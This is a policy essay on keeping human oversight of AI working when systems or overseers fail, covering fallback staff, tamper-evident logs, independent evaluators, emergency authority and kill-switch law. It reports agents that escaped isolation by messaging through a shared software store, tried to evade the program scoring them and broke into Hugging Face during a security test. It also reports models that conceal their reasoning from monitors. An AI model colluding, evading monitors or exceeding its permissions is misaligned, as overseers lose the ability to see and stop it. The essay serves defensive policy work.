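Many organisations name staff as their fallback if an AI system fails. Shelby objects that a fallback with a written plan but no resources "is not a control". Staff are a working fallback only if there are enough of them, they can still work without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep their skills.

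Shelby sorts each AI system that an organisation depends on by what would happen if it disappeared. A system is *substitutable* if the organisation could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable effort. It is *degradable* if the organisation could fall back on something slower or simpler, such as manual work or a program with fixed rules, without exceeding the disruption it can tolerate. Otherwise it is *irreducible*, and the service fails when the AI does. If a bank replaces its rule-based program for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model, the new system is degradable as long as the bank maintains the old program. Once the bank scraps the old program, the system becomes irreducible, even if the bank's risk register still lists it as degradable.

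The doctrine comes from financial regulation. British regulators require firms to set outage limits for their important services and to show that they can stay within them. Shelby points out that such limits miss the typical AI failure, in which the system keeps answering on time but the answers get worse. An organisation therefore also needs to define how many wrong answers count as a failure, and to keep testing the system on cases with known answers. Otherwise nobody will know to call the fallback staff, even if they are ready.

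Shelby argues for the framework from existing rules and gives three invented examples, but no data on whether firms that follow it recover faster. Even so, it is hard to dispute the central claim that a plan will fail when used if it assigns work to people who can't do it.

A related proposal, written with chemical plants in mind, would have institutions prove that they can operate safely for 72 hours with their AI tools switched off. Their evidence would include how long staff take to bring the process under stable manual control, how many errors they make, and what share of them have practised. A plant might aim for stable control within 30 minutes. Chemical plants have separate safety equipment that shuts down a dangerous process within seconds, with or without AI, so the test mainly measures what people do next. In the proposal's imaginary exercise, a junior operator has never run the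 equipment without AI and has only seen it done in training slides. No plant has published test results that show whether 72 hours is demanding or easy.

An oversight body should also adjust the length of the 72-hour test to its own outage limits. The imaginary oversight body, for example, has 10 days to secure the developer's logs, so a three-day test would end before that deadline.

An organisation that tests whether its staff can work without AI should decide which tools to switch off. Switching off every AI tool is the right test for a general outage or for a failure that might affect all of them. If the concern is one developer's model, a more realistic test removes everything that comes from that developer or runs on its computers, and lets staff use the rest. Some organisations will find that this removes more than they expected, because software suppliers often build another company's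 model into their products.

### Records that an agent cannot alter

An AI agent's account of its actions is the weakest kind of evidence, because the agent may have misunderstood what it did or misreported it. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. The systems the agent acts on provide a better record. If an agent sends a payment order, the bank's computer logs it regardless of what the agent writes in its notes.

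Engineers can protect such a log in four steps:

1. They run the recording program on a machine to which the agent has no password.
2. They let other programs add entries but never change or delete them.
3. They attach to each entry a short code calculated from its contents and from the code before it, so that altering an old entry makes every later code wrong.
4. They regularly send the newest code to an outsider, such as the regulator.

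Without the fourth step, a developer could rewrite the whole log and recalculate all the codes, and nobody would notice. The steps prove that nobody has changed the entries since they were written, but don't guarantee that the entries were true or complete to begin with.

An intended restriction may not hold in practice. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. But the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to an investigation by the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research that Perez cites. They communicated through a shared store of software components that OpenAI had intended them to read but not modify. Before an overseer trusts a log that agents supposedly can't write to, someone should try to write to it from an agent's account.

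The same incident shows why one set of records may not be enough. Hugging Face's records were enough to stop the intrusion, but the source stayed unknown until OpenAI traced the activity to its agents four days later. The oversight body in the worked example had only five hours to restore its view of what a system was doing. With only the victim's records, it might know that an attack was under way but not whom to order to stop it. It could ask developers to deposit, in advance, a way to recognise their agents' traffic, such as a list of the network addresses the agents use.

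Stopping a system can also destroy evidence. Perez notes that cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 but not passed, would require developers to preserve the model and its operating data when the government orders a stop. Chinese rules on human-like chatbots, in force since the same month, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to restrict or stop the service and store the records. Both deal with records that exist at the time of the stop. Continuously copying the logs elsewhere is safer, because the copies are complete up to the last few seconds even if someone cuts the power.

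### Evaluation tools and the computers that run them

Overseers can't read millions of log entries by hand, so they search them with software that increasingly includes AI models. The best model for the job may be sold by the developer under investigation. Using that model is risky even if it has no tendency to protect its developer.

If an overseer monitors a developer's systems with one of the developer's own models, the monitor may miss the monitored model's errors, because the two probably share training data and methods. The developer can see what the overseer asks, and so learn what it suspects, unless the contract and the technical set-up prevent this. The developer can also change the model without notice, and the model may become unavailable when the overseer needs it most. In June 2026, a US government directive on Fable 5 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew the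 model from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. An overseer that relied on Fable 5 to monitor Anthropic's systems would have lost its monitoring for nineteen days, as a side effect of a directive from another part of government.

A tool is independent if the overseer can choose a version and keep running it without the developer's permission. The overseer could use a model whose developer has published the files needed to run it, store a copy and test it on known cases. Such a model will often be less capable than the newest ones, but it can still be adequate for sorting logs, and staff can learn its faults because they stay the same.

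The system under evaluation also shouldn't be able to reach the tools that evaluate it. In July the OpenAI agents tried to evade the automated program that scored them, and METR and Redwood Research concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how that program worked. An overseer can protect its tools by keeping them on separate machines and keeping some tests secret from both the developer and its models.

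All this requires computing power that the developer doesn't control. The amount is modest, because running a stored model over a set of logs takes far less computing than training one. Owning the machines doesn't guarantee independence. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, Tran (2026) observes that the owner of a facility may still depend on a supplier for software, updates and security. An overseer that rents may still be independent if it can move to another provider. Tran notes that leaving a cloud company can involve rewriting applications, transferring large datasets, replacing the systems that manage passwords and monitoring, and retraining staff. An overseer that rents from a company with a stake in the developer should do most of that work before a crisis and keep a working account with another provider.

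The hardest problem is getting access to models that developers keep private. Even an overseer with its own computers can't test such a model unless the developer hands it over or lets the overseer query it.

### Who lets outside evaluators in

In the United States, outsiders can test the most advanced models largely because the developers have agreed to it. Government testers have had access since August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Perez describes two voluntary additions from 2026. Executive Order 14,409 directs officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. In September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,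 which Trump called "morally binding". It recommends that each company have an independent external auditor or evaluator.

The European Union has a stronger legal basis in Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to do so. An outside research group can't use this power unless the Commission appoints it.

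Voluntary access can produce good evidence. The first public account of the July incident described a single system that strayed while pursuing its test objective. In late August, reports by OpenAI and by METR and Redwood Research instead described hundreds of cooperating agents. But the developer was willing to have the incident examined. Voluntary access is weakest when the developer and the overseer are in dispute, which is likely after a serious failure. A company that expects a lawsuit may have sound legal reasons to refuse access.

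Perez therefore proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a decision to stop a system would be based. To help in recovery, this right would have to work within hours. A power to demand documents within 30 days would suit an annual inspection, but the documents would reach the imaginary oversight body long after its deadline. The law could require developers to set up the evaluators' accounts in advance and keep them working, so that nobody has to negotiate access during the emergency.

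An evaluator's independence depends not only on legal access but also on who chooses it, who pays it, and whether it needs permission to publish. A developer that can replace its evaluator next year can influence this year's findings. Staffing matters too. Tran notes that even regulators with strong legal powers may have too few qualified staff to use them.

### When separate checks fail together

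When a safeguard is in doubt, overseers often add another. The second helps less if it would fail for the same reasons as the first.

Suppose that two checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same action in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of cases. Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses have a common cause, for example that both checks read the same log and an agent has altered it. The common cause makes both checks fail in 2 per cent of cases. Each check also misses another 8 per cent for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide in 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64 per cent, of cases. Together the checks miss about 2.6 per cent. If *p* is the share of actions that each check misses and *c* is the share of those misses that have a common cause, then:

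Both miss = *c* × *p* + ((1 − *c*) × *p*)²

The table shows the result for several values of *c*, and the effect of adding a third check of the same quality that is vulnerable to the same common cause.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checks all miss | Three checks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| A fifth | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

A third check reduces failures tenfold if the checks' misses are unrelated, but it barely helps if they have a fifth of their misses in common, because adding similar checks cannot bring the failure rate below the 2 per cent that they all miss. The overseer would do better to keep two checks and halve the share of misses they have in common, which lowers the failure rate to 1.8 per cent. It could do that by having one check read the developer's logs and the other read the cloud company's.

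Nobody knows *c* in advance, but an overseer can estimate it by planting known faults and comparing which ones each check misses. With 1,000 planted faults, the overseer should expect about 10 joint misses if the checks are unrelated and about 26 if a fifth of the misses have a common cause. With only 100 faults, the expected numbers are 1 and 2.6, which are too close to tell apart. The estimate also covers only the kinds of fault the overseer thought to plant.

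Two monitoring tools with different brand names may run on the same underlying model, and models from different companies may have been trained on much the same data. Shelby adds that a single firm can't see how many others rely on its AI supplier, so some common causes of failure are visible only to a regulator that can see the whole sector. Human reviewers can also share a common cause of failure if they all took the same training course or report to the same manager.

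Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, identifies a common cause of failure that changing suppliers would not remove. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but its leaders still have to answer to legislators, and politicians can replace them. These checks are independent today, so a weak one doesn't disable the others, but they all rely on people who can judge how well the bank is doing. If an AI system became so capable that nobody could judge its work, then explanation, questioning and dismissal would all fail at once. Rost reasons about a hypothetical superintelligent authority, so this is an argument about where oversight is heading, not a finding about current systems. A milder version could arise much sooner in an office where every reviewer has lost, or never learned, the same skill.

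### What it costs, and what people can still judge

Critics of independent capacity reasonably object that it is expensive to maintain people and machines that are usually idle, and that people without AI may be unable to judge an advanced model anyway.

Rotation answers much of the first objection, because the reserve doesn't have to be idle. Suppose analysts work twice as fast with AI and each spends one day in ten without it. The body loses 5 per cent of its output. However much faster the AI makes them, the loss can't exceed 10 per cent, since they still use it on the other nine days. They can spend the tenth day re-examining cases the AI has handled, which gives them practice and gives the body a continuing check on the AI. Whether one day in ten is enough to maintain a skill is unknown, because the skill studies compared people with and without AI and did not measure how much practice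 prevents a loss.

Using more than one supplier costs more, because the body pays for a second contract and has to keep both tools working. Shelby recommends a software layer between an organisation's applications and the models they use, so that staff can replace a model without rebuilding everything. The layer makes switching easier, but all the models depend on it, so it should be simple and the body should be able to run it without outside help.

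Older tools are often the cheapest backup, since the organisation already has them. A rule that blocks any payment above a set amount will miss a fraud made up of small payments, but an agent can't get a larger payment through by arguing for an exception, and staff know exactly what the rule does. Someone still has to update the rules as the work changes, or they will be useless by the time anyone needs them.

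The objection that people can't judge advanced models is correct for some tasks. Few people could check an advanced model's research unaided in the time an emergency allows. But recovery often requires checking only what a model did. A competent investigator with ordinary tools can verify that a model contacted a computer outside its permitted list, used a password nobody had given it, or reported a different action from the one in a bank's log, even without understanding how the model found a flaw in a program. Any one of these is reason enough to suspend the system while others investigate further.

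Hugging Face's experience in July supports a mixed approach. Its defenders succeeded without a diagnosis, which suggests that the narrow task is often feasible. But OpenAI credits both Hugging Face's security team and its agents, so the defenders used AI too, and it had to be AI that the attackers didn't control. Rost notes research in which weaker supervisors could partly oversee stronger models, which gives some reason to hope that an older, well-understood model can help people watch a newer one.

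A system can pass narrow checks by staying within its permissions and still give bad advice, as the hospital's scan-reading tool did when it missed bleeds for a month. People need evidence about results to catch such failures, but Rost warns that a sufficiently capable system could anticipate and shape the measures used to judge it. The hospital can protect at least one measure by having radiologists read a random sample of scans and record their findings before the tool's output appears. The tool should not be able to identify which scans are in the sample.

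## Deciding who acts when the normal authority cannot

Independent evidence and tools help little if nobody has the authority to use them. The person who normally decides may be unreachable, newly dismissed, under political pressure or misled by false reports. Fallback authority is the power an organisation gives someone else, in advance, to decide in such cases. A plan for it covers who takes over, which powers they receive, what triggers the transfer, how they prove their authority, when it ends and who reviews its use.

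### How governments plan for missing leaders

If a US president dies, the vice president takes over. Next in line are the Speaker of the House of Representatives, the president pro tempore of the Senate, and then the cabinet in a fixed order. Federal agencies keep similar lists for their own leaders. These use job titles instead of names so that they stay correct when people move on, and agencies try to include someone who works in another region. When almost everyone in the presidential line gathers for the State of the Union address, one cabinet member, called the designated survivor, stays in a secure place elsewhere so that a single attack on the Capitol can't kill everyone in the line.

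A successor also needs a valid legal claim to the job. In August 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security, Chad Wolf, had taken office under an invalid order of succession. A federal judge later set aside an immigration memorandum Wolf had signed. If an official whose appointment was similarly in doubt ordered a company to stop an AI system, the company could fight the order in court while the system kept running.

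The imaginary oversight body had only four hours to spare when stopping an escaped model. If its staff called the people on the list one at a time and waited an hour for each to answer, four unanswered calls would use up those hours. They could instead call everyone at once and give the decision to the most senior person who answers within 15 minutes.

Successors don't always need every power of the office. Agencies give officials particular powers through written delegations, which state the limits, whether the official may pass the powers on, and when they begin and end. An AI oversight body could let its night duty officer suspend a system and order the developer to save its logs, but not ban the system permanently or let it resume. It usually makes sense to let more officials suspend a system than restart one, because a needless suspension tends to do less damage than a wrongful restart.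 Systems that hospitals or power grids rely on are an exception and need tighter rules for both powers.

When a whole office is out of action, devolution moves its essential functions to staff at another site, who must already have the necessary powers, records and training. A devolution plan can have an active trigger, which is an order from the leaders, or a passive trigger, which takes effect without an order, for example when headquarters misses its scheduled check-ins. AI oversight needs passive triggers too, because leaders who believe a false report will see no reason to hand over power.

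The hardest trigger is one the office-holder disputes. Under the 25th Amendment to the US Constitution, the vice president can declare the president unable to serve only if a majority of the cabinet agrees, which stops the vice president from taking power alone. The president can reply that no inability exists, and then resumes power unless the vice president and a cabinet majority repeat the declaration within four days. If they do, Congress normally has 21 days to settle the matter, and keeping the president out takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

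The US government also sets one of four readiness levels. At the lowest, staff work in their usual offices. At the highest, the designated leaders and continuity staff are already at their alternate sites. Before a developer starts a risky test, an AI oversight body could raise its own level by putting successors on call and checking that they can log in.

Successors may have to prove their authority to people who don't know them. US presidents carry a card with codes that identify them to the officers who would carry out a nuclear order. An oversight body's successors need a similar way to identify themselves when they give orders to a cloud company, because anyone can send an urgent email and AI can imitate a minister's voice. Perez warns that a system that obeys any plausible request is as easy to hijack as it is to stop. The body could give each successor a hardware key that signs orders,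 and send the company a list of valid keys in advance. The company would check that the signature is genuine and that the signer has the power to give the order, using equipment that the suspect AI can't reach. These checks have to be quick. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 in June 2026, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

The transfer also needs a clear end, or two people may give conflicting orders. In November 2021 President Biden signed a letter passing power to Vice President Harris before a colonoscopy under anaesthetic. He took the power back with a second letter 85 minutes later. That worked because nobody doubted that he was fit to resume. When an overseer has lost power because its judgement failed, someone else should decide when it gets that power back.

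### When the reviewing body cannot meet

Emergency laws often rely on a legislature to review what a successor has done, but the legislature may be unable to act either. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, two US think tanks set up the Continuity of Government Commission to study how Congress, the presidency and the courts could recover from a catastrophic attack. In 2003 the Commission warned that the House of Representatives had no quick way to replace its members. Only an election can fill a House seat, and special elections took four months on average, whereas most states let their governor appoint a temporary senator. An attack on the House could leave it unable to meet, or leave a handful of survivors passing laws that the public might not accept as legitimate.

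The Commission proposed a constitutional amendment that would let Congress provide for temporary appointments. Congress instead passed a law in 2005 to speed up special elections after mass deaths, and the Commission later criticised this law as inadequate. In 2011 the Commission proposed an interim court of senior judges for times when the Supreme Court lacks the six justices it needs to hear a case. The interim court's decisions could be appealed to the Supreme Court once it had enough justices again.

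An AI failure may happen while a legislature is on holiday or deadlocked, though it is unlikely to kill the members. If a stop order lapses without the legislature's approval, a dangerous system could restart because nobody held a vote, but if the order continues without approval, nobody is checking it. An interim court is a useful model because it can review the order immediately, and the normal authority can revisit the court's decision later.

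Even without a catastrophe, smaller bodies can lose their ability to decide. The US Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees, including whistleblowers. From January 2017 to March 2022, it had too few members to decide cases because the government left its seats empty.

### How often authority is what is missing

Perez also examined why nobody stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database. In 340 of these, someone could have stopped it and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the legal authority to carry it out or compel it was missing in 506 cases and the technical means were missing in 126.

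Institutions were also responsible for most of the 241 stops that did occur. Companies and other private organisations decided on 76, agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off another 34. Built-in technical cut-offs, the nearest thing to a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

By contrast, in 30 of the 35 incidents where a stop for an agentic system was possible but absent, the missing element was technical. A better succession plan would not have helped in those 30 cases, because the successor would have had no working way to stop the system. However, 15 of the 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents, so the figure is weak evidence about agents like those OpenAI was testing in July. Perez also made this breakdown after seeing the data and describes it as exploratory.

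The coding has larger problems. The two language models agreed in about 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models agreed, chosen mostly from the harder cases, and changed the coding of five. There is no agreement figure for the choice between a legal and a technical gap.

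As Perez acknowledges, the main result depends on a debatable coding rule. The rule counts deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as legal gaps, on the grounds that victims mainly lack a legal right to have the content removed. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Counting all 249 as technical gaps would lower the legal share from 80 to 41 per cent. Perez's own check reversed only the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement between the models, and lowered the share to 68 per cent.

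Another coding choice probably hides some cases of missing authority. The models' codes often differed when an operator could have switched off its own system but had no duty to. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted such cases among the 340 in which a stop was available but unused. Fallback authority is designed for these cases, since the operator didn't act and nobody else could force it to.

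### What the law provides

By early October 2026, Perez had found a binding stop requirement in seven of forty instruments: the EU's AI Act, two Korean framework acts, Vietnam's AI law, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. An instrument counts if it lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a private party to carry one out, or requires developers to build in the means to do so. The count covers enacted laws, including several not yet in force. Only three of the seven, one each from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The other four restrict a service or its use.

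| Jurisdiction | Who can stop a system or service | Trigger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Deployers must suspend use; national authorities can restrict or recall systems; the European Commission can restrict or recall general-purpose models | For deployers, a reason to think there is a risk; for national authorities, an official evaluation or a persistent breach of formal rules | No public authority can use the stop button that the law requires |
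| Korea | The head of any central agency can request an emergency shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause | Imminent harm to life or body | No agency is clearly in charge |
| Vietnam | Developers and providers must respond; state agencies can require suspension or recall | Usually a serious incident | The power usually starts after the harm |
| China | Providers of human-like chatbots must limit or stop a service; regulators can suspend or stop generative AI services | A major security threat for providers; a serious violation or a refusal to correct one for regulators | Several departments share enforcement |
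| United States | No AI-specific law lets an authority halt a running system; California makes providers revoke some licences | In California, a change that removes the system's ability to label its output | Officials must borrow powers from other laws |

The EU gives many actors the power to stop an AI system but makes none of them responsible for the whole response. A company that deploys a high-risk system must judge whether it has become risky, but relies on the provider's instructions to do this. It can suspend its own use, but the same system can keep running elsewhere. A national authority can order corrective action, but the operator may have up to 15 working days to take it. The Commission can have a general-purpose model withdrawn from the market. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Much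 of this would help with a system that has persistent faults, but would be too slow for an agent that can copy itself within hours.

Korea's emergency power comes closer to what a fallback plan needs, because imminent harm triggers it and many officials can use it. If one agency head is unreachable, another can make the request. But if every agency can act, each may assume that another will. Korea could fix this by naming a lead agency and the order in which others take over. Its newer AI act, in force since January 2026, doesn't do this. It lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

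Perez considers Vietnam's allocation of responsibility the most complete of any national law in the survey. Developers and providers must act after a serious incident, and state agencies can step in without waiting for them to fail. The authority can also request the suspension of older systems that the law temporarily exempts if they pose a risk of serious harm, even before an incident occurs.

In the United States, Executive Order 14,409 gives AI security tasks to five senior officials without naming a lead. The government intervened in June 2026 through an export-control directive from the Commerce Department, whose head was not one of the five.

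### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year and offers it to others. Supporters quoted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, argue that no current law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a malfunctioning system.

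Four kinds of incident could trigger an order:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

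A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days after receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for the report.

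All four triggers exclude structured testing, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face intrusion began inside a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill might not have applied to it. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July, two days before Lieu introduced the bill, but the sponsor's draft is dated 13 July, so the drafters may not have had such a case in mind.

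The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that senators have discussed a different power, which would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. That power alone would not stop a model already in use. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

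Even if the Kill Switch bill passes, it won't be a complete fallback plan. It leaves the decision to the Secretary of the department where succession went wrong in 2019 and 2020, and it doesn't let anyone outside the department act if the Secretary won't.

### Three AI cases

The table shows how a fallback plan might work in three situations that an AI overseer could face. The arrangements are illustrative.

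| Part of the plan | Developer's leaders can't or won't act | Agency has lost staff, funding or independence | Agency's AI tools are suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | The developer's safety officer if leaders are absent; a public agency if they refuse | A state authority, with a court to issue orders | A separate team that doesn't use those tools |
| Powers | Suspend the system and save its logs | Demand evidence and ask the court for a stop | Examine the original evidence and decide |
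| Trigger | No confirmed stop by a set hour | Too few qualified staff, or no answer to a request by the deadline | The tools fail on cases with known answers, or their developer comes under investigation |
| Proof | A signed order that cloud companies can verify | A court order | Signing keys stored away from the suspect tools |
| End | The agency and developer agree on normal supervision, or a court ends the order | An outside auditor confirms that the agency can work again | An outside evaluator clears or replaces the tools |
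| Review | A court | A higher court | The agency's head and an outside evaluator |

If a developer's leaders are absent, the company can solve the problem itself by giving a safety officer written authority to suspend any system. If the leaders refuse to act, adding more executives to the list won't help much, because they all work for the same board and face the same commercial pressure. The authority has to pass to an outside agency. Setting a fixed deadline for this avoids an argument about motives, since the agency only has to show that the developer hasn't confirmed that the system is stopped.

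The agency may then need to bypass the developer. Perez proposes letting it order cloud companies and other infrastructure operators to interrupt a particular activity. No law in the survey is addressed to them, so for now the agency might have to ask for their help. The response to the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, shows the limits of asking. Security firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but a participant later recalled that the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have left.

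An outside agency also has to learn that the leaders are refusing to act. California and Connecticut now forbid developers of the most advanced AI from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to certain authorities. These laws may help a warning reach officials in time, but they don't give officials the power to stop the system.

*AI policy must fail gracefully*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, addresses the case of a weakened agency. It argues that AI policy should still work when the executive branch fails, just as an aircraft can land after losing an engine. US policy has relied on executive agencies for both expertise and enforcement, but that can change quickly. The Trump administration, for example, rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in its first week. The essay recommends writing powers into statutes and dividing them among Congress, the courts and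 the states.

One of the essay's examples is the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would let a whistleblower take a case to federal court if the Department of Labor failed to decide it within 180 days. A hostile department therefore couldn't block the case indefinitely by refusing to decide it. The essay concedes that the department might issue a rushed or badly reasoned decision instead, but even then the department would have to take a public position.

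A deadline of 180 days is far too long for an emergency stop, but the same mechanism could work with a deadline of a few hours. A state attorney general with evidence of danger could ask the federal agency to act, and go to court if it didn't answer in time. Making the state wait for the federal deadline to pass would reduce the risk of conflicting orders. An agency that has lost its independence may answer on time but wrongly, so the court would also need the power to overturn a refusal.

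Most state attorneys general lack the technical staff to build such a case. The essay suggests a federally funded assistance network based at the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, to give states and courts neutral help. It also suggests restoring the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress independent scientific advice until it lost its funding in 1995. The commission is a risky place for a network meant to withstand political pressure, because President Trump dismissed two of its commissioners in March 2025.

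States can be a fallback only if federal law leaves them enough power. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, a 19 November summary from one of the bill's sponsors described a new approach that would keep more protective state laws, but no revised text had followed by the end of the month. Asterisk acknowledges that divided authority can also slow down an administration with good policies.

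When an agency's AI tools are suspect, the agency can keep its legal powers, but people who don't depend on those tools should make the decisions. The agency should keep this team separate from its software, much as a government keeps a designated survivor away from an event its other leaders attend. Once the tools make a set number of errors on cases with known answers, staff should be able to call in the team without the agency head's approval, because the head might rely on the faulty tools when deciding whether to stop using them.

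Perez recommends that a supervising authority plan how to operate without any system it may order stopped. A small agency that can't maintain a second team could arrange to borrow one, perhaps from another country's AI safety institute. The agreement should settle access to confidential evidence in advance, because otherwise the borrowed team may not be legally allowed to read the logs.

### Preventing the abuse of emergency powers

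A government could use a power to stop AI systems to punish companies that displease it. Asterisk reports that the US defence department retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, including by trying to designate the company a supply-chain risk. A power to switch off Anthropic's models would have let the department make a stronger threat. An ambitious official could also abuse fallback rules by declaring the normal authority unfit and taking its place.

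Perez would allow an emergency order only when it is necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. The order would have to identify the activity to stop, limit the disruption to other users, and give reasons. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Those affected could get a prompt review, and recipients could verify who issued the order.

Narrow scope makes it harder to invent an excuse for an order. The Kill Switch bill requires a proportionate response, but its loss-of-control trigger is so broad that it could apply whenever a system pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, even if the consequences are trivial. Advanced models do this often enough that a hostile Secretary could probably find grounds to act against any large developer. The bill is also too narrow in one way, because the Secretary can act only after determining that an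 incident has occurred. Perez's test of serious and imminent harm would be harder to abuse and would allow earlier action.

Stated reasons help only if someone independent can examine them. Under the bill, the Secretary would explain the decision to Congress but would have no express duty to explain it to the company. Some evidence will be too sensitive to publish because it could show others how to misuse the model. The Secretary could still give the company a summary and show the full evidence to a judge.

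Automatic expiry is a weak safeguard when renewal is easy. Under US law a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979 and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. Requiring a fresh justification, as Perez suggests, should make renewal harder, especially if a court has to approve it. An order could also lapse while the agency itself is out of action and nobody can renew it, so the court should be able to extend an order briefly on its own initiative. The Kill Switch bill sets no expiry date.

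Prompt review has to come from someone other than the official who gave the order. Under the bill, a company that used its full 48 hours could wait seven days for an answer from the Secretary who gave the order, and the court has no deadline to rule. Meanwhile, the company would face penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Keeping an order in force during an appeal is reasonable, because a dangerous system could otherwise keep running, but it makes a fast review more important. A law could require a court hearing within, say, three days.

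Authentication stops outsiders from forging orders, but it does not stop officials from abusing their genuine powers. Requiring two signatures would help prevent abuse, although it could block an urgent order if one signatory is missing. Suppose each official is reachable 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Requiring two particular officials would work 81 per cent of the time (0.9²). Accepting any two out of three would work about 97 per cent of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1), which is better than relying on one official alone. The three should come from separate institutions, because the second signature would add little protection if the president could dismiss all of them.

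## Declaring a failure and containing the system

Even a successor with full legal powers can't act until somebody notices that oversight has failed and declares it. The first hours and days then go into stopping the system, saving the evidence and keeping essential services running while people investigate. OpenAI's timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how long it can take to notice and declare a failure, even at a company with working monitoring tools.

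### Why oversight failures go unnoticed

When an overseer can no longer see what a system is doing, the work usually carries on as before, so the failure is harder to notice than a server crash, which stops people's work.

For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety about how to detect a loss of control. They found that oversight weakens as an agent proves useful. People read its output less critically, lose track of what it has changed, and gradually let it make decisions they never meant to hand over. No alarm would go off, because the agent is doing its job well. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that monitors need to watch how people respond to an agent as well as what the agent does. An office could record how long reviewers spend on each item and how often they reject one. If both figures fall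 while the workload rises, the reviewers may no longer be checking the work.

Agents can also drift. Perez describes an assistant that moves beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step would justify stopping it. One study Perez cites found that a simple monitor could flag about 95 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. If an agent takes a step every few seconds, an automatic control could respond in time but a person could not.

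Outsiders can see little of this. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces outsiders could look for, such as unusual traffic to the few cloud companies that run advanced models. But the most revealing records are private, and the team concludes that public sources alone aren't enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The first warning will therefore usually come from the operator or a victim.

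Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's visible reasoning, the notes many models write while they work on a task. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without such notes. They have also become better at controlling what the notes show when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. These tests measure what models can do when instructed, not what they tend to do unprompted. But the institute also found that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning, which is a problem for anyone planning to detect failures.

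### The July 2026 incident

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. Agents running this model and others used a shared software store to post messages to each other, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The table follows the timeline OpenAI published in August.

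| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still using the store to communicate in June |
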